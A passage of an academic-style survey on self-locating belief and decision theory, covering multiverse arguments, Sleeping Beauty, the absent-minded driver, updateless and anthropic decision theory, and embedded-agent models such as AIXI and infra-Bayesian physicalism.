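Isaacs and colleagues developed their comparison to answer a question about physics: whether the fact that our universe supports life is evidence that there are many others. A universe with laws like ours seems to have had only a tiny chance of supporting life. Ian Hacking and White said this isn't evidence of other universes. A gambler who rolls a double six would be wrong to conclude that there were many earlier rolls, because earlier rolls wouldn't have made a double six on this roll any more likely.

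Isaacs and colleagues test this with a small model. There is either one universe, with probability 2/3, or four, with probability 1/3. Each universe has a one in ten chance of containing an observer and is randomly assigned one of four colours. If you find yourself in a black universe, your credence that there are four rises from 0.33 to 0.63 under self-sampling, 0.66 under Halpern's rule and 0.67 under self-indication. If every universe were certain to contain an observer, self-sampling would leave your credence at 0.33, but self-indication would still raise it to 0.67, so the support for many universes under self-indication does not depend on life being unlikely.

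They then prove a result that explains the agreement. Suppose universes are independent, each contains life with probability p, and evidence depends only on what is in one's own universe. Then any rule that treats worlds alike when they match in every respect relevant to evidence must favour n universes over one, as long as n is more than 1 and less than 1/p.

Schwarz, in *The tyranny of the objective*, objects to the probabilities they start from. If p = 0.1, the probability that at least one universe contains life is 0.1 with one universe and 0.19 with two, which seems to favour two. But Schwarz notes that, on their approach, one can fail to be an observer only in a world with no observers. If there are two universes and one is empty, all the probability goes to the inhabited one, which he finds implausible. If we instead give each of the two universes an equal share, whether or not it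 contains life, the probability that one's own is inhabited is 0.1 on either hypothesis. Finding life around us then favours neither, as Hacking and White said. The theorems are sound, but they don't settle whether one's starting probabilities should have the form the theorems require.

More broadly, Schwarz thinks philosophers are wrong to treat objective belief as the normal kind and self-locating belief as a special case, a complaint that also bears on Ismael's picture. We perceive how things are here and now. Someone who sees that it is raining can infer that it rains at some point in history, but this objective belief is derived from the self-locating one. A robot's map is derivative in the same way, but it is what lets the robot plan from another room.

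Others question Elga's assumption that Beauty should treat her two tails wakings as equally likely. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) consider Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance out of scattered matter and briefly have experiences like ours. Suppose the universe contains 999 of them for every ordinary person with the same experiences. If you consider yourself equally likely to be any of these observers, your credence that you are an ordinary person should be 0.001. Giving ordinary people more weight would raise that credence, but Dogramaci and colleagues find that such a bias leads to puzzles about deferring to known chances and to one's own future beliefs.

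Beauty's case shows how an agent's credence can conflict with chance. Suppose she thinks that, given tails, Tuesday is r times as likely as Monday, with r between 0 and 1. If she wants to have credence 1/2 in heads when she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads on waking has to be 1/(2 + r). With r = 1/2, this is 0.4. So her belief about what day it is, given tails, affects how likely she thinks heads is, even though that belief isn't about the coin. She can match the coin's chance both before and after she learns the day only if r is 0, which means being certain on waking that it is Monday.

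### Separate records, shared evidence

An agent can store the two kinds of information separately whichever rule it follows. Its credence in any centred world is

P(world and place) = P(world) × P(place | world).

An agent can keep one record of what the world might be like and, for each possibility, another of where in that world it might be. The rules differ in what the agent must work out to revise the first record. With Halpern's rule, it only has to check whether any place in a world fits its evidence. With self-indication, it has to count the places that fit, and with self-sampling, it also has to count the observers in places that don't fit.

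So Ismael's claim about storage still holds, but it doesn't imply that an agent can update its picture of the world without considering its own location. For the robot that was unsure of its map, learning which cell it was in also provided evidence about where the doors were.

Sometimes it is uncontroversial that the number of matching places should count. Suppose a ship in fog is equally likely to be in any of ten coves. One chart shows a chapel in one of them, and a rival chart shows chapels in three. All the rules agree that seeing a chapel favours the rival chart by three to one. The ship sailed into one particular cove, so the crew can ask how likely it was to end up beside a chapel on each chart. No similar process made you the seventh person, or made this waking the one Beauty is having now. Self-sampling and self-indication both treat an observer's place as though it were chosen at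 random, but they disagree about the set it was chosen from.

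## A driver who cannot tell which junction he is at

Sleeping Beauty only has to decide what to believe, but Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe someone in a similar position who has to act, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man in a bar is planning his midnight drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The junctions look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

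### The plan and the second thoughts

The driver can't follow the policy "drive on at the first junction and turn off at the second", just as Ann couldn't put her bins out on Tuesday only. If he always turns off he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. Suppose he drives on with probability p at each junction. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

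4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to drive on two times out of three, and it is worth 4/3 on average.

When he comes to a junction, he may wonder which one it is. If he made 900 trips with this plan, he would arrive at the first junction 900 times and at the second 600 times. Three-fifths of his arrivals would be at the first, so his credence that he is there should be 3/5.

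Suppose he now reconsiders p. If he is at the first junction, a new value of p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Weighting these by his credences gives

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is greatest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. Keeping to 2/3 is worth only 1.6, so he seems to have a good reason to change his mind. Yet he always knew he would reach a junction, and his preferences have not changed. If he had chosen 1/3 in the bar, the trip would have been worth only 1.

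His new choice also changes the credence used in the calculation that led to it. A driver who drives on one time in three seldom reaches the second junction, so his credence that he is at the first should be 3/4, and the same calculation then recommends driving on with probability 1/2. The recommendations settle only at p = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this is the only plan he would keep after recalculating, although it is worth only 1.19 when judged from the bar.

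The driver could instead let his credence vary with p from the start. His credence that he is at the first junction is then 1/(1 + p), and the expected payoff becomes

2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p),

which is greatest at about 0.53. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend this answer. They argue that the driver does learn something at a junction, namely that he hasn't already turned off onto the bad road. But the formula divides by 1 + p, the average number of junctions per trip, so it gives the average payoff per junction. A trip that ends at home or at the motel counts twice because it passes two junctions, although it pays only once. Milano and Perea accept that 2/3 is still best from the bar. If the driver could bind himself to a plan there, they think neither 2/3 nor 0.53 would be a rational choice, which is an awkward result for a theory of what he should do.

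### Leaving the other junction alone

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. On their view, a driver at one junction can decide only what he does there, so he should treat his choice at the other junction as fixed. Suppose he expects to drive on with probability q at the other junction. His credence that he is at the first is 1/(1 + q), and his two options are worth

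turning off now: 4q / (1 + q)
driving on now: (4 − 2q) / (1 + q).

When q is 2/3, driving on and turning off are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. If q were lower, he would do better to drive on, and if it were higher, to turn off, so 2/3 is the only stable plan. Driving on is worth (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) more than turning off. The two calculations agree because the numerator is the slope of the curve he worked with in the bar.

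Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same repair in their original paper and proved that every best advance plan passes this test. But the repair didn't satisfy them, and in a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would make the driver think that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do at an identical junction later.

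The repair also requires the driver to be able to choose at random. If he can't, his best plan is always to drive on, but neither that plan nor always turning off is stable. If he expects always to drive on, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction, so turning off is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1. If he expects always to turn off, he must be at the first junction and should drive on.

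Some bad plans pass the test. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the end of the road 2. The driver should always drive on. But if he expects always to turn off, he will conclude that he is at the first junction and that driving on would only take him to the second exit, where he would turn off and get 0. So he turns off and sees no reason to change his plan. He can find the better plan only by considering a change at both junctions together.

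### Choosing the policy from outside

The driver could avoid these difficulties by doing what he decided in the bar. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a general theory under which this is the right choice, now known as updateless decision theory. Dai treats an agent as a program that receives an input X, containing all its memories and everything it senses, and returns an output. The agent's description of the world is also a program. The agent finds every point where the world program runs it on input X, and picks the output with the best results overall.

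In a later post on the driver, Dai writes the trip as a few lines of code. The code calls the driver's decision program once and, if the program returns "drive on", calls it again. The input is the same both times except for a string of random digits, and the best policy is to turn off for a third of the possible strings. The driver never has to work out how likely he is to be at the first junction.

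Such an agent can still learn. In another of Dai's examples, it predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white ones, and it is scored for accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls remaining, so after one red ball is drawn, the agent gives a probability of 4/9 that the next will be red. This matches the answer a Bayesian would get by conditionalizing, but Dai's agent gives it because its input includes the list of earlier draws. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a version in which the agent finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input, and then looks up its answer.

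The policy view can recommend acts that look foolish once the facts are in. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it foresaw that you would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth

1/2 × (−100) + 1/2 × 10,000 = $4,950.

An updateless agent therefore pays even when it sees that the coin has landed heads and that paying will bring it nothing. It doesn't narrow down the worlds it cares about in response to either self-locating information or objective information, such as how the coin landed.

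### Decisions without a credence in heads

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, applies a similar idea to Sleeping Beauty. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. To find the most she should pay, Armstrong uses only the coin's chance of 1/2 and the fact that she will make the same choice at every waking. Suppose she wants to raise as much money as she can for some cause. If she pays £x per coupon, she loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails, when she buys two. Her policy is worth

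1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy for anything less than 2/3. She bets like someone whose credence in heads is 1/3, but nothing in the argument gives her that credence.

She may instead regard her two tails wakings as different people and want to maximise their average gain. The policy is then worth 1/2 − x, and she should pay no more than 1/2, like someone whose credence in heads is 1/2. If she also includes k other people in the average, her top price is (2k + 2)/(3k + 4). This equals her credence in tails under self-sampling when she counts k other mornings of her life, a parallel Armstrong notes. Her choice of whom to care about replaces the seemingly arbitrary choice of who counts as an observer.

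Armstrong treats the presumptuous philosopher in the same way. Suppose everyone in her position can bet on the larger universe. If she cares about total winnings, she should accept even very unfavourable odds, because a trillion times more people would win if the universe is large than would lose if it is small. If she cares about average winnings, she should want even odds. Neither choice requires her to tell the physicists that the larger universe is more likely.

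The argument so far assumes that the copies are identical. Armstrong extends it to other agents using self-confirming linkings, which are assumptions about how two agents' decisions are related that come true if both agents believe them. Two identical agents will choose alike even if they believe they will choose differently, so only the belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming. Under anthropic decision theory, agents should adopt self-confirming linkings. Armstrong admits that the theory also needs an agreed way of dividing the gains when the agents differ.

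### Which beliefs fit the best plan

An agent that does form credences about its location can still follow the best advance plan, depending partly on how it evaluates its options. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what an act would bring about, while under evidential decision theory it also considers what the act would be evidence for. Let t be Beauty's credence in tails. On the causal theory, she considers only the coupon in front of her and pays up to t. On the evidential theory, buying it is evidence that she buys at her other waking too, so she pays up to 2t/(1 + t).

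Similarly, the one-third rule gives the driver credences that match how often he arrives at each junction. Under the one-half rule, he gives each possible trip the same probability he gave it in the bar, and divides that probability equally among the junctions the trip passes.

| Rule for credences | Decision theory | Most that Beauty pays | How often the driver drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Causal | 2/3 | 2/3 |
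| One third | Evidential | 4/5 | 0.53 |
| One half | Causal | 1/2 | 0.74 |
| One half | Evidential | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| None: best advance plan | | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If the coin lands tails, there are two coupons. Beauty can account for the second one in her credence, by following the one-third rule, or in the value she assigns to buying, by using evidential decision theory. If she does both, she counts the second coupon twice, and if she does neither, she leaves it out. Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that everyone should bet at the odds that match a credence of 1/3, and that people whose credence is 1/2 can do so by adopting evidential decision theory.

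Counting the second coupon twice can lead to a certain loss. Suppose Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins 65p on heads and loses 60p on tails, which is slightly in her favour. At each waking she can buy a coupon for 75p, and she does because her limit is 80p. She ends up 10p worse off either way, because on heads she wins 65p on the bet and loses 75p on the coupon, and on tails she loses 60p on the bet and makes 25p on each of two coupons.

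Vincent Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) shows that believers in 1/2 can also be trapped in this way, as the example of the coloured paper illustrates. Under Halpern's rule, Beauty's credence in tails rises to 2/3 when she sees a colour. If she also takes her choice on seeing red as evidence of what she would choose on seeing blue, she too will pay up to 80p. Her pairing is safe only if her choice is evidence solely about wakings that look exactly the same.

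In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer studied these pairings for forgetful agents in general. The best advance plan is always compatible with causal theory combined with a general form of the one-third rule, as Piccione and Rubinstein's proof about stable plans already implied. It is also always compatible with evidential theory combined with a general form of Halpern's rule. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats both pairings as alternatives to choosing the best plan in advance. An agent can meet either standard with a worse plan, so neither is equivalent to choosing the best one. For example, the driver who always turned off when he should have driven on met the causal standard.

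Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the causal pairing to agents whose choices others predict. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box holds $1,000. Under causal theory, the agent should normally take both boxes, since it can't change what is in them. But if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent might be the simulation. If its credence in this is 1/2, taking only the closed box is worth $499,500 more, even under causal theory.

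Some of the beliefs this approach requires are hard to accept. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea has a twin who decides twice, each time as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea and usually followed the majority. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should have credence 1/7 that she is the real one. The approach picks her beliefs about where she is so that the right act follows from them, and she may have no other reason to hold them. Also, if a tiny change in an agent's policy can make others' behaviour change abruptly, there are cases in which no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs will always allow the best plan.

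### Dr Evil's duplicate

In a story Elga published in 2004, self-locating doubt makes Dr Evil surrender. He is about to destroy the Earth from his fortress on the moon when he receives a message from philosophers on Earth. They have made a perfect duplicate of him and put it in a copy of his fortress, where it is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate if it tries to fire and treat it well if it surrenders.

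Nobody can reach Evil on the moon, so the threat to the duplicate would not worry him if he were sure who he was. But his experiences are just like the duplicate's, so Elga argues that he should think he is equally likely to be either. Evil can't rule out being the duplicate by looking at the moon outside his window, because the duplicate would also believe, wrongly, that he could see it.

Suppose that firing is worth G to Evil if he really is on the moon, that torture would cost him T, and that surrendering is worth nothing either way. If d is his credence that he is the duplicate, he should surrender when

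dT > (1 − d)G.

With d = 1/2, he should surrender if torture would harm him more than destroying the Earth would benefit him. The objective news that a duplicate exists affects him only because it makes him unsure which of the two he is.

This depends on Evil wanting to avoid torture for himself, whoever he turns out to be. If he cared only about destroying the Earth, he would fire, because firing helps if he is on the moon and does no harm to his cause if he isn't. Alternatively, before the message, he might have cared only about the man then on the moon. In that case he would have planned to fire whatever messages came, and an agent that stuck to its advance plans would fire.

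Evil might instead care equally about everyone with his mind. A policy of firing is then worth G − T, so he should surrender if T is greater than G, as Elga's Evil does. Nobody could tell from his surrender whether he had credence 1/2 that he was the duplicate or cared about both men.

### Goals about oneself

Armstrong points out that two nationalists can live by the same motto, "my country right or wrong", and want opposite things because they live in different places. Identical copies whose only goal is "everything to me!" likewise want different outcomes. No single outcome is best by all their preferences, so it isn't clear which one a policy chosen from outside should promote.

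To apply the theory to selfish agents, Armstrong has to decide what counts as oneself. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, a machine creates one person, who is equally likely to be Sleeping Beauty or an otherwise identical Snow White. If it lands tails, the machine creates both. Each person it creates can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. If Beauty cares only about the physical individual called Beauty, the policy of buying at price x is worth

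1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4,

and she should pay up to 2/3. If she also identifies with whoever exists on heads, because that person has the same mind, the 0 becomes −x and she should pay only up to 1/2. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept. The argument also needs an extra principle, that agents should choose alike in any two situations where the same joint choices give each agent the same results. Armstrong grants that a causal decision theorist could reject this.

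The conflict is sharper when a selfish agent finds out which copy she is. Suppose two copies wear badges numbered 1 and 2, and copy 1 can press a button that gives her £10 and takes £20 from copy 2. Before seeing their badges, both would favour a policy of not pressing, because pressing loses them an average of £5 each. Once copy 1 has read her badge, she has every reason to press if she cares only about herself. Under the policy view, she should still give up the £10 to spare copy 2, whom she doesn't care about, a £20 loss.

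Defenders of the policy view can reply that she would have wanted to bind herself earlier. But if the machine has only just made her, she had no earlier self. They can also reply that her goals should not have contained an "I". In Dai's theory, an agent's preferences are about how whole worlds turn out, and Dai leaves open how to translate other preferences into this form. For a single robot that has to keep its battery charged, a designer might use a private name, as Millikan suggested. This won't work for two copies that run the same program, because the name would stand for the same robot in both. For each copy to look after its own battery, the program has to determine from its inputs which robot it is running on.

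### What the inputs carry

Suppose the driver's car has a counter that shows how many junctions he has passed. He can then adopt the policy "drive on at 0, turn off at 1", which is worth 4 instead of 4/3. He can choose this policy in the bar without any credence about where he will be when he uses it, but to carry it out he has to read the counter, which gives him self-locating information. The same is true of any policy that prescribes different actions at different places.

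The counter needn't be reliable. If it gives the wrong number one time in ten, the driver gets past the first junction with probability 0.9. At the second, he turns off with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1, so the same policy is worth

0.9 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) = 3.33.

To work this out, he has to know how the readings depend on his position, but he doesn't have to turn a reading into a credence. The policy view therefore uses the self-locating information but not the credence. Without the counter, the driver had no such information, because his inputs were the same at both junctions.

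For most agents, moving this information into a policy's inputs makes little difference to what they should do. Piccione and Rubinstein note that when an agent forgets nothing, a plan is best in advance exactly when the agent would have no reason to change it along the way. The driver's two calculations give different answers because he forgets, and similar conflicts can arise when an agent has duplicates or when others act on predictions of its behaviour.

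Even an agent that forgets nothing can save a lot of work by tracking where it is. A complete policy has an entry for every possible history of inputs, and a robot whose sensor reports only "door" or "no door" has more than a million possible histories after 20 readings. The robot in the five-cell corridor could plan from five credences, one for each cell, instead of its whole history.

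## A predictor that is part of the world it predicts

AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, has no record of where it is and, as defined, needs none. Marcus Hutter (2000) introduced it in *Towards a universal theory of artificial intelligence based on algorithmic probability*, combining decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. AIXI starts with almost no assumptions and learns only from its inputs.

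At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an input, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are computer programs that turn a sequence of actions into a sequence of inputs. AIXI drops every program that disagrees with the inputs so far, and gives each remaining program q the weight

2^(−length of q in bits).

It then works out the expected reward of every possible plan and takes the first action of the best one.

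Suppose only two programs still fit, one 20 bits long and the other 23. Their weights are in an 8 to 1 ratio, so AIXI has credence 8/9 in the first and 1/9 in the second. The first program predicts a reward of 1 if AIXI presses the left button and 0 if it presses the right. The second predicts 0 for left and 10 for right. The expected reward is therefore 8/9 for left and 10/9 for right, so AIXI presses the right button.

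This calculation only concerns what AIXI will receive if it acts in a certain way. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to a man called Alexei playing a video game. Alexei can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Another character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store it in full detail, and she is made of the same kind of parts as the world. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded agents.

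AIXI can't represent itself as part of the world it predicts. All its hypotheses are programs, but no program can do exactly what AIXI does, so none of them describes a world with AIXI in it. Each program also takes AIXI's actions as input from outside. AIXI therefore can't represent that a fire in the server room might change how it makes decisions.

AIXI uses its hypotheses as well as any planner could, although its definition doesn't separate objective from self-locating information. A short program that predicts a robot's inputs may well compute a whole building and then what a camera in one corner would detect, but AIXI uses only the predicted inputs. This would refute Ismael's claim if she meant it to cover every conceivable agent, but AIXI can do without the separation only because it has unlimited computing power, much as a table of moves can replace a map if there is room to store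 the table.

### A bridge between the world and the inputs

In *Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI thinks of its environment as having a slot into which the agent fits. They describe an alternative in which the agent keeps three things:

- knowledge of itself that it gets by introspection, such as what its input registers contain
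- hypotheses about what the universe is like
- a bridging hypothesis that connects the two.

Suppose a robot's register reads "light". One of the robot's hypotheses about the world is that the building has two cameras, one facing a window and the other the inside of a cupboard. This doesn't determine what the register should read, so the robot also needs a bridging hypothesis, such as "my register shows what the window camera detects", which predicts "light". A rival bridging hypothesis that names the cupboard camera predicts "dark".

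The bridging hypothesis also translates between physical states and inputs. A description of the building in terms of voltages doesn't specify whether a high voltage in the camera's cable counts as "light" or "dark", so the robot could know exactly which camera was its own and still misread it. A bridging hypothesis therefore contains both self-locating information and information about how physical states encode the robot's inputs.

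Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure that this is the right structure. They doubt that babies learn this way, and they mention a worry about "views from nowhere", which they attribute to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Each hypothesis describes a world as if from outside, which is perhaps a strange thing for something inside the world to do.

The point about babies is more about how an agent gets its model than what the model should contain. A robot that maps a building starts with distances from itself and ends up with a floor plan that doesn't depend on where the robot is. But a complete objective model of the world would have to include the agent and everything in its memory, and the agent can't fit a full copy of itself inside itself. So its objective model has to be approximate, at least where it describes the agent.

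### What a location costs

Hutter himself later argued that a description of the world is incomplete without the observer's place in it. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) writes a theory as two programs. The first, q, computes the whole history of a universe. The second, s, picks out of that history what one observer in it perceives. Among the pairs that reproduce the observer's experience so far, one should choose the pair with the smallest value of

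length(q) + length(s).

The length of s includes the cost of saying where the observer is. One yes-or-no answer, or bit, can halve a list of candidates, so picking out one of N equally placed observers takes log₂ N bits. For 10¹¹ observers this is

log₂ 10¹¹ = 11 × log₂ 10 ≈ 11 × 3.32 ≈ 36.5 bits.

Under AIXI's weighting rule, adding 36.5 bits to a hypothesis divides its weight by 2^36.5, or about 10¹¹. Each observer gets an equal share of their world's weight.

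By the same method, Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits to pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 bits to pick out one of seven billion people, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for known physics would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. Specifying one person's location therefore adds little to the length of the full description. This is why astronomers could move the Earth out of the centre of the universe without making their theory worse. They had to add a calculation of how the planets look from a moving Earth, but they saved more by simplifying the planets' motions.

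The cost of the location becomes important in theories on which everything exists. Write the whole numbers in binary, one after another:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 1000 …

A very short program can write out all the binary numbers in order, and the resulting string contains every finite pattern of bits, including a complete record of our universe. But to find a particular pattern, one needs its location. The pattern 1011 is the binary form of eleven, so it occurs as the eleventh number in the list. The shortest general way to write "eleventh" in binary is 1011, so the location is as long as the pattern itself. As a theory, the program contains almost no information about the world, and its user has to supply the entire record of the universe as the location.

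In a less extreme theory, every universe that a program could compute exists. The location has to specify the program that computes ours, which amounts to writing down the laws of physics after all. The theory and the location together are slightly longer than they would be for ordinary physics alone.

The same trade can happen on a small scale. Suppose physics has 20 constants, and each takes 30 bits to specify. A theory of a single universe must include all 600 bits. A theory on which every combination of values exists somewhere leaves them out, but an observer then needs 600 bits to say which universe she is in. The value of a constant is objective information on the first theory and self-locating information on the second. The two theories score the same under Hutter's rule, apart from small overheads, and he concludes that there is no sharp distinction between a universe and a multiverse.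 A system can therefore keep the two kinds of information apart and still be unsure which kind a given fact is, because this can depend on what the world is like.

The figure of 36.5 bits also assumes that every observer's label has the same length. If a program lists people in order of birth, "number seven" is a short label however many people come later. So under Hutter's rule, being seventh needn't be evidence that few people will follow, whereas under the self-sampling assumption it is. But Hutter's rule favours observers who are easy to describe. It makes me more likely to be the millionth person than someone with a less round number, which is hard to justify.

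### An agent that looks for its own program

Hutter's 111 bits cover only the location. A robot also has to translate between physics and its inputs, and between its commands and its motors. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021) think these bridge rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. The laws don't help specify the rules, because modern physics gives no observer a special role. Kosoy and Appel suggest that for an agent like AIXI, the inputs of a robot are about as hard to specify as those of a random clump of dust, so before the agent has any data, it finds both sources of input equally plausible.

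Kosoy and Appel argue that even a few thousand bits can matter, in answer to the reply that an ideal predictor learns them after a few thousand bits' worth of mistakes. Practical learners, they point out, can do far worse. For example, an agent that gets a reward only for entering the right password may have to try nearly every possible password, and each extra binary digit doubles the number of possibilities.

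They have another objection, which more data doesn't obviously remove. "All my pixels are black" is a very short description of an agent's inputs, but the corresponding physical event takes much longer to describe. An agent that prefers short programs will therefore take seriously the idea that the laws of nature change when somebody covers its camera. Counting the length of the bridge rules against a hypothesis also makes an agent easy to manipulate. Suppose that beings in another universe simulate the agent's surroundings and make the simulation's bridge rules 30 bits shorter than the real ones. If the two hypotheses are otherwise equally long, the agent will consider the simulation hypothesis about a billion times more likely.

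Kosoy and Appel's alternative needs no bridge rules. Their agent has beliefs about the physical world and about what every program would output, and it uses them to work out which programs the world is running. It then locates itself by looking for its own source code among those programs and determining which inputs the world runs it on.

In this theory, the world runs a program only if something physical depends on the program's output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later development of the theory, gives the example of 7 × 9. If somebody has entered it into a working calculator, the display would have been different had the answer been different. To apply this test, an agent has to leave the answer open, even for simple arithmetic. The theory therefore replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, and the agent chooses the policy that does best in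 the worst case, which is what "infra-Bayesian" refers to.

In an example from Kosoy, an agent can see either a red room or a green one, and the world may run the agent's program on red, green, both or neither. The agent doesn't assume that it exists, so a theory that predicts its existence, as the theory of evolution does for us, has more influence on its decisions. Kosoy's own theory records that the program has received the input "red", but not where in the universe this happened. If two identical red rooms each contain a copy of the agent, there is no further question in Kosoy's theory about which copy the agent is. The same would be true of Lewis's two gods if they ran the same program on the same inputs.

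This means the agent needs little information to locate itself, but it does need its own source code, which works like the private name that Millikan proposed. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that giving AIXI the same preferences among hypotheses would require including the agent's code in the specification. Their agent starts with information about which thing in the world it is, while an agent with bridge rules has to learn it.

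The original theory also implied that an agent must never prefer that the world run fewer computations, so the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome and an extra world can never make things worse. When a reader asked how the theory could describe humans, who can imagine fates worse than death, Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know." *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this restriction by changing the rule for which programs count as running. Kosoy and Appel had not proved that their agents learn faster than what they call Cartesian agents, which stand outside their environment, though this was part of the motivation.

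### A map that changes the road

An agent that has located itself in the world still has to predict what it will do there. The ship's chart affected where the ship went, but not the coast it showed. A model that includes the agent's own future actions affects the actions it predicts, because the agent uses the model to choose them.

Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong. If it shows the road going left, they will build to the right. No map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows about the builders. If the builders instead follow whatever map they get, every map will be accurate, and the mapmaker's knowledge doesn't determine which one to draw.

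Self-fulfilling predictions of the second kind can ruin a plan. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and wants as much money as possible. If it already knows that it will take the $5, then P(it takes the $10) = 0, and its credence about what would happen if it took the $10 is

P(it gets $10 and it takes the $10) / P(it takes the $10) = 0/0.

It can't compare the two options, because it has ruled one of them out.

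Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that reasons by logical proof and takes $5 when it could have taken $10. The agent knows its own program and searches for a proof of how much it will get from each choice. If it finds a proof that the $5 is better, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." Suppose there is a proof of S. Given enough time, the agent will find it and take the $5. The first half of S is then true, and so is the second half, because in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this about itself, and the logician Martin Löb showed that any system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

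This agent goes wrong because it treats a prediction about its choice as a fact when making that choice. More information about where it is would not help, because it already knows which program in the world is its own.

The contrary road builders need a different solution. When two agents each try to predict the other by running the other's program, neither finishes, because each run contains another run. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed that a reflective oracle can avoid this in theory. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, and a reflective oracle answers questions about the probable output of machines that may themselves consult it.

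Suppose a machine asks the oracle, "Is the probability that I output 1 greater than 1/2?" and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always says yes, the machine always outputs 0, and if it always says no, the machine always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle says yes with probability 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the one case in which the rules allow the oracle to answer at random. The oracle can therefore answer this machine consistently, and Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can do so for all machines at once.

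An agent like AIXI that uses such an oracle can include worlds containing agents like itself among its hypotheses. It therefore gives the true hypothesis positive probability from the start, which game theorists call having a grain of truth. Although the agent still needs unlimited computing power, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a program with random inputs can approximate one version of it better and better over time.

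### Predicting actions and inputs together

A more direct way to put AIXI into its own world is to have it predict its actions the same way it predicts its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that generate the whole history of alternating actions and inputs.

They test its predictor on about the simplest environment there is, one that copies each action back as the next input. A history might begin

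0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 …

where every second digit repeats the one before it. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly. Suppose it starts by giving the hypothesis "each input copies the last action" a weight of 1/1,000. The probability it assigns to the whole run of inputs can then never fall below 1/1,000. Every time it gives the correct input a probability of only 1/2, it uses up a factor of 2, so it can do this at most nine times.

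Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint predictor has no such protection. If an adversary chooses the actions, the probability that the predictor gives to the whole run of inputs can fall towards zero, and it never becomes confident in predicting the copies. The predictor adjusts the weights of its hypotheses according to how well they predict both the actions and the inputs, so a program that gets every input right can lose weight to programs that happen to guess the actions better.

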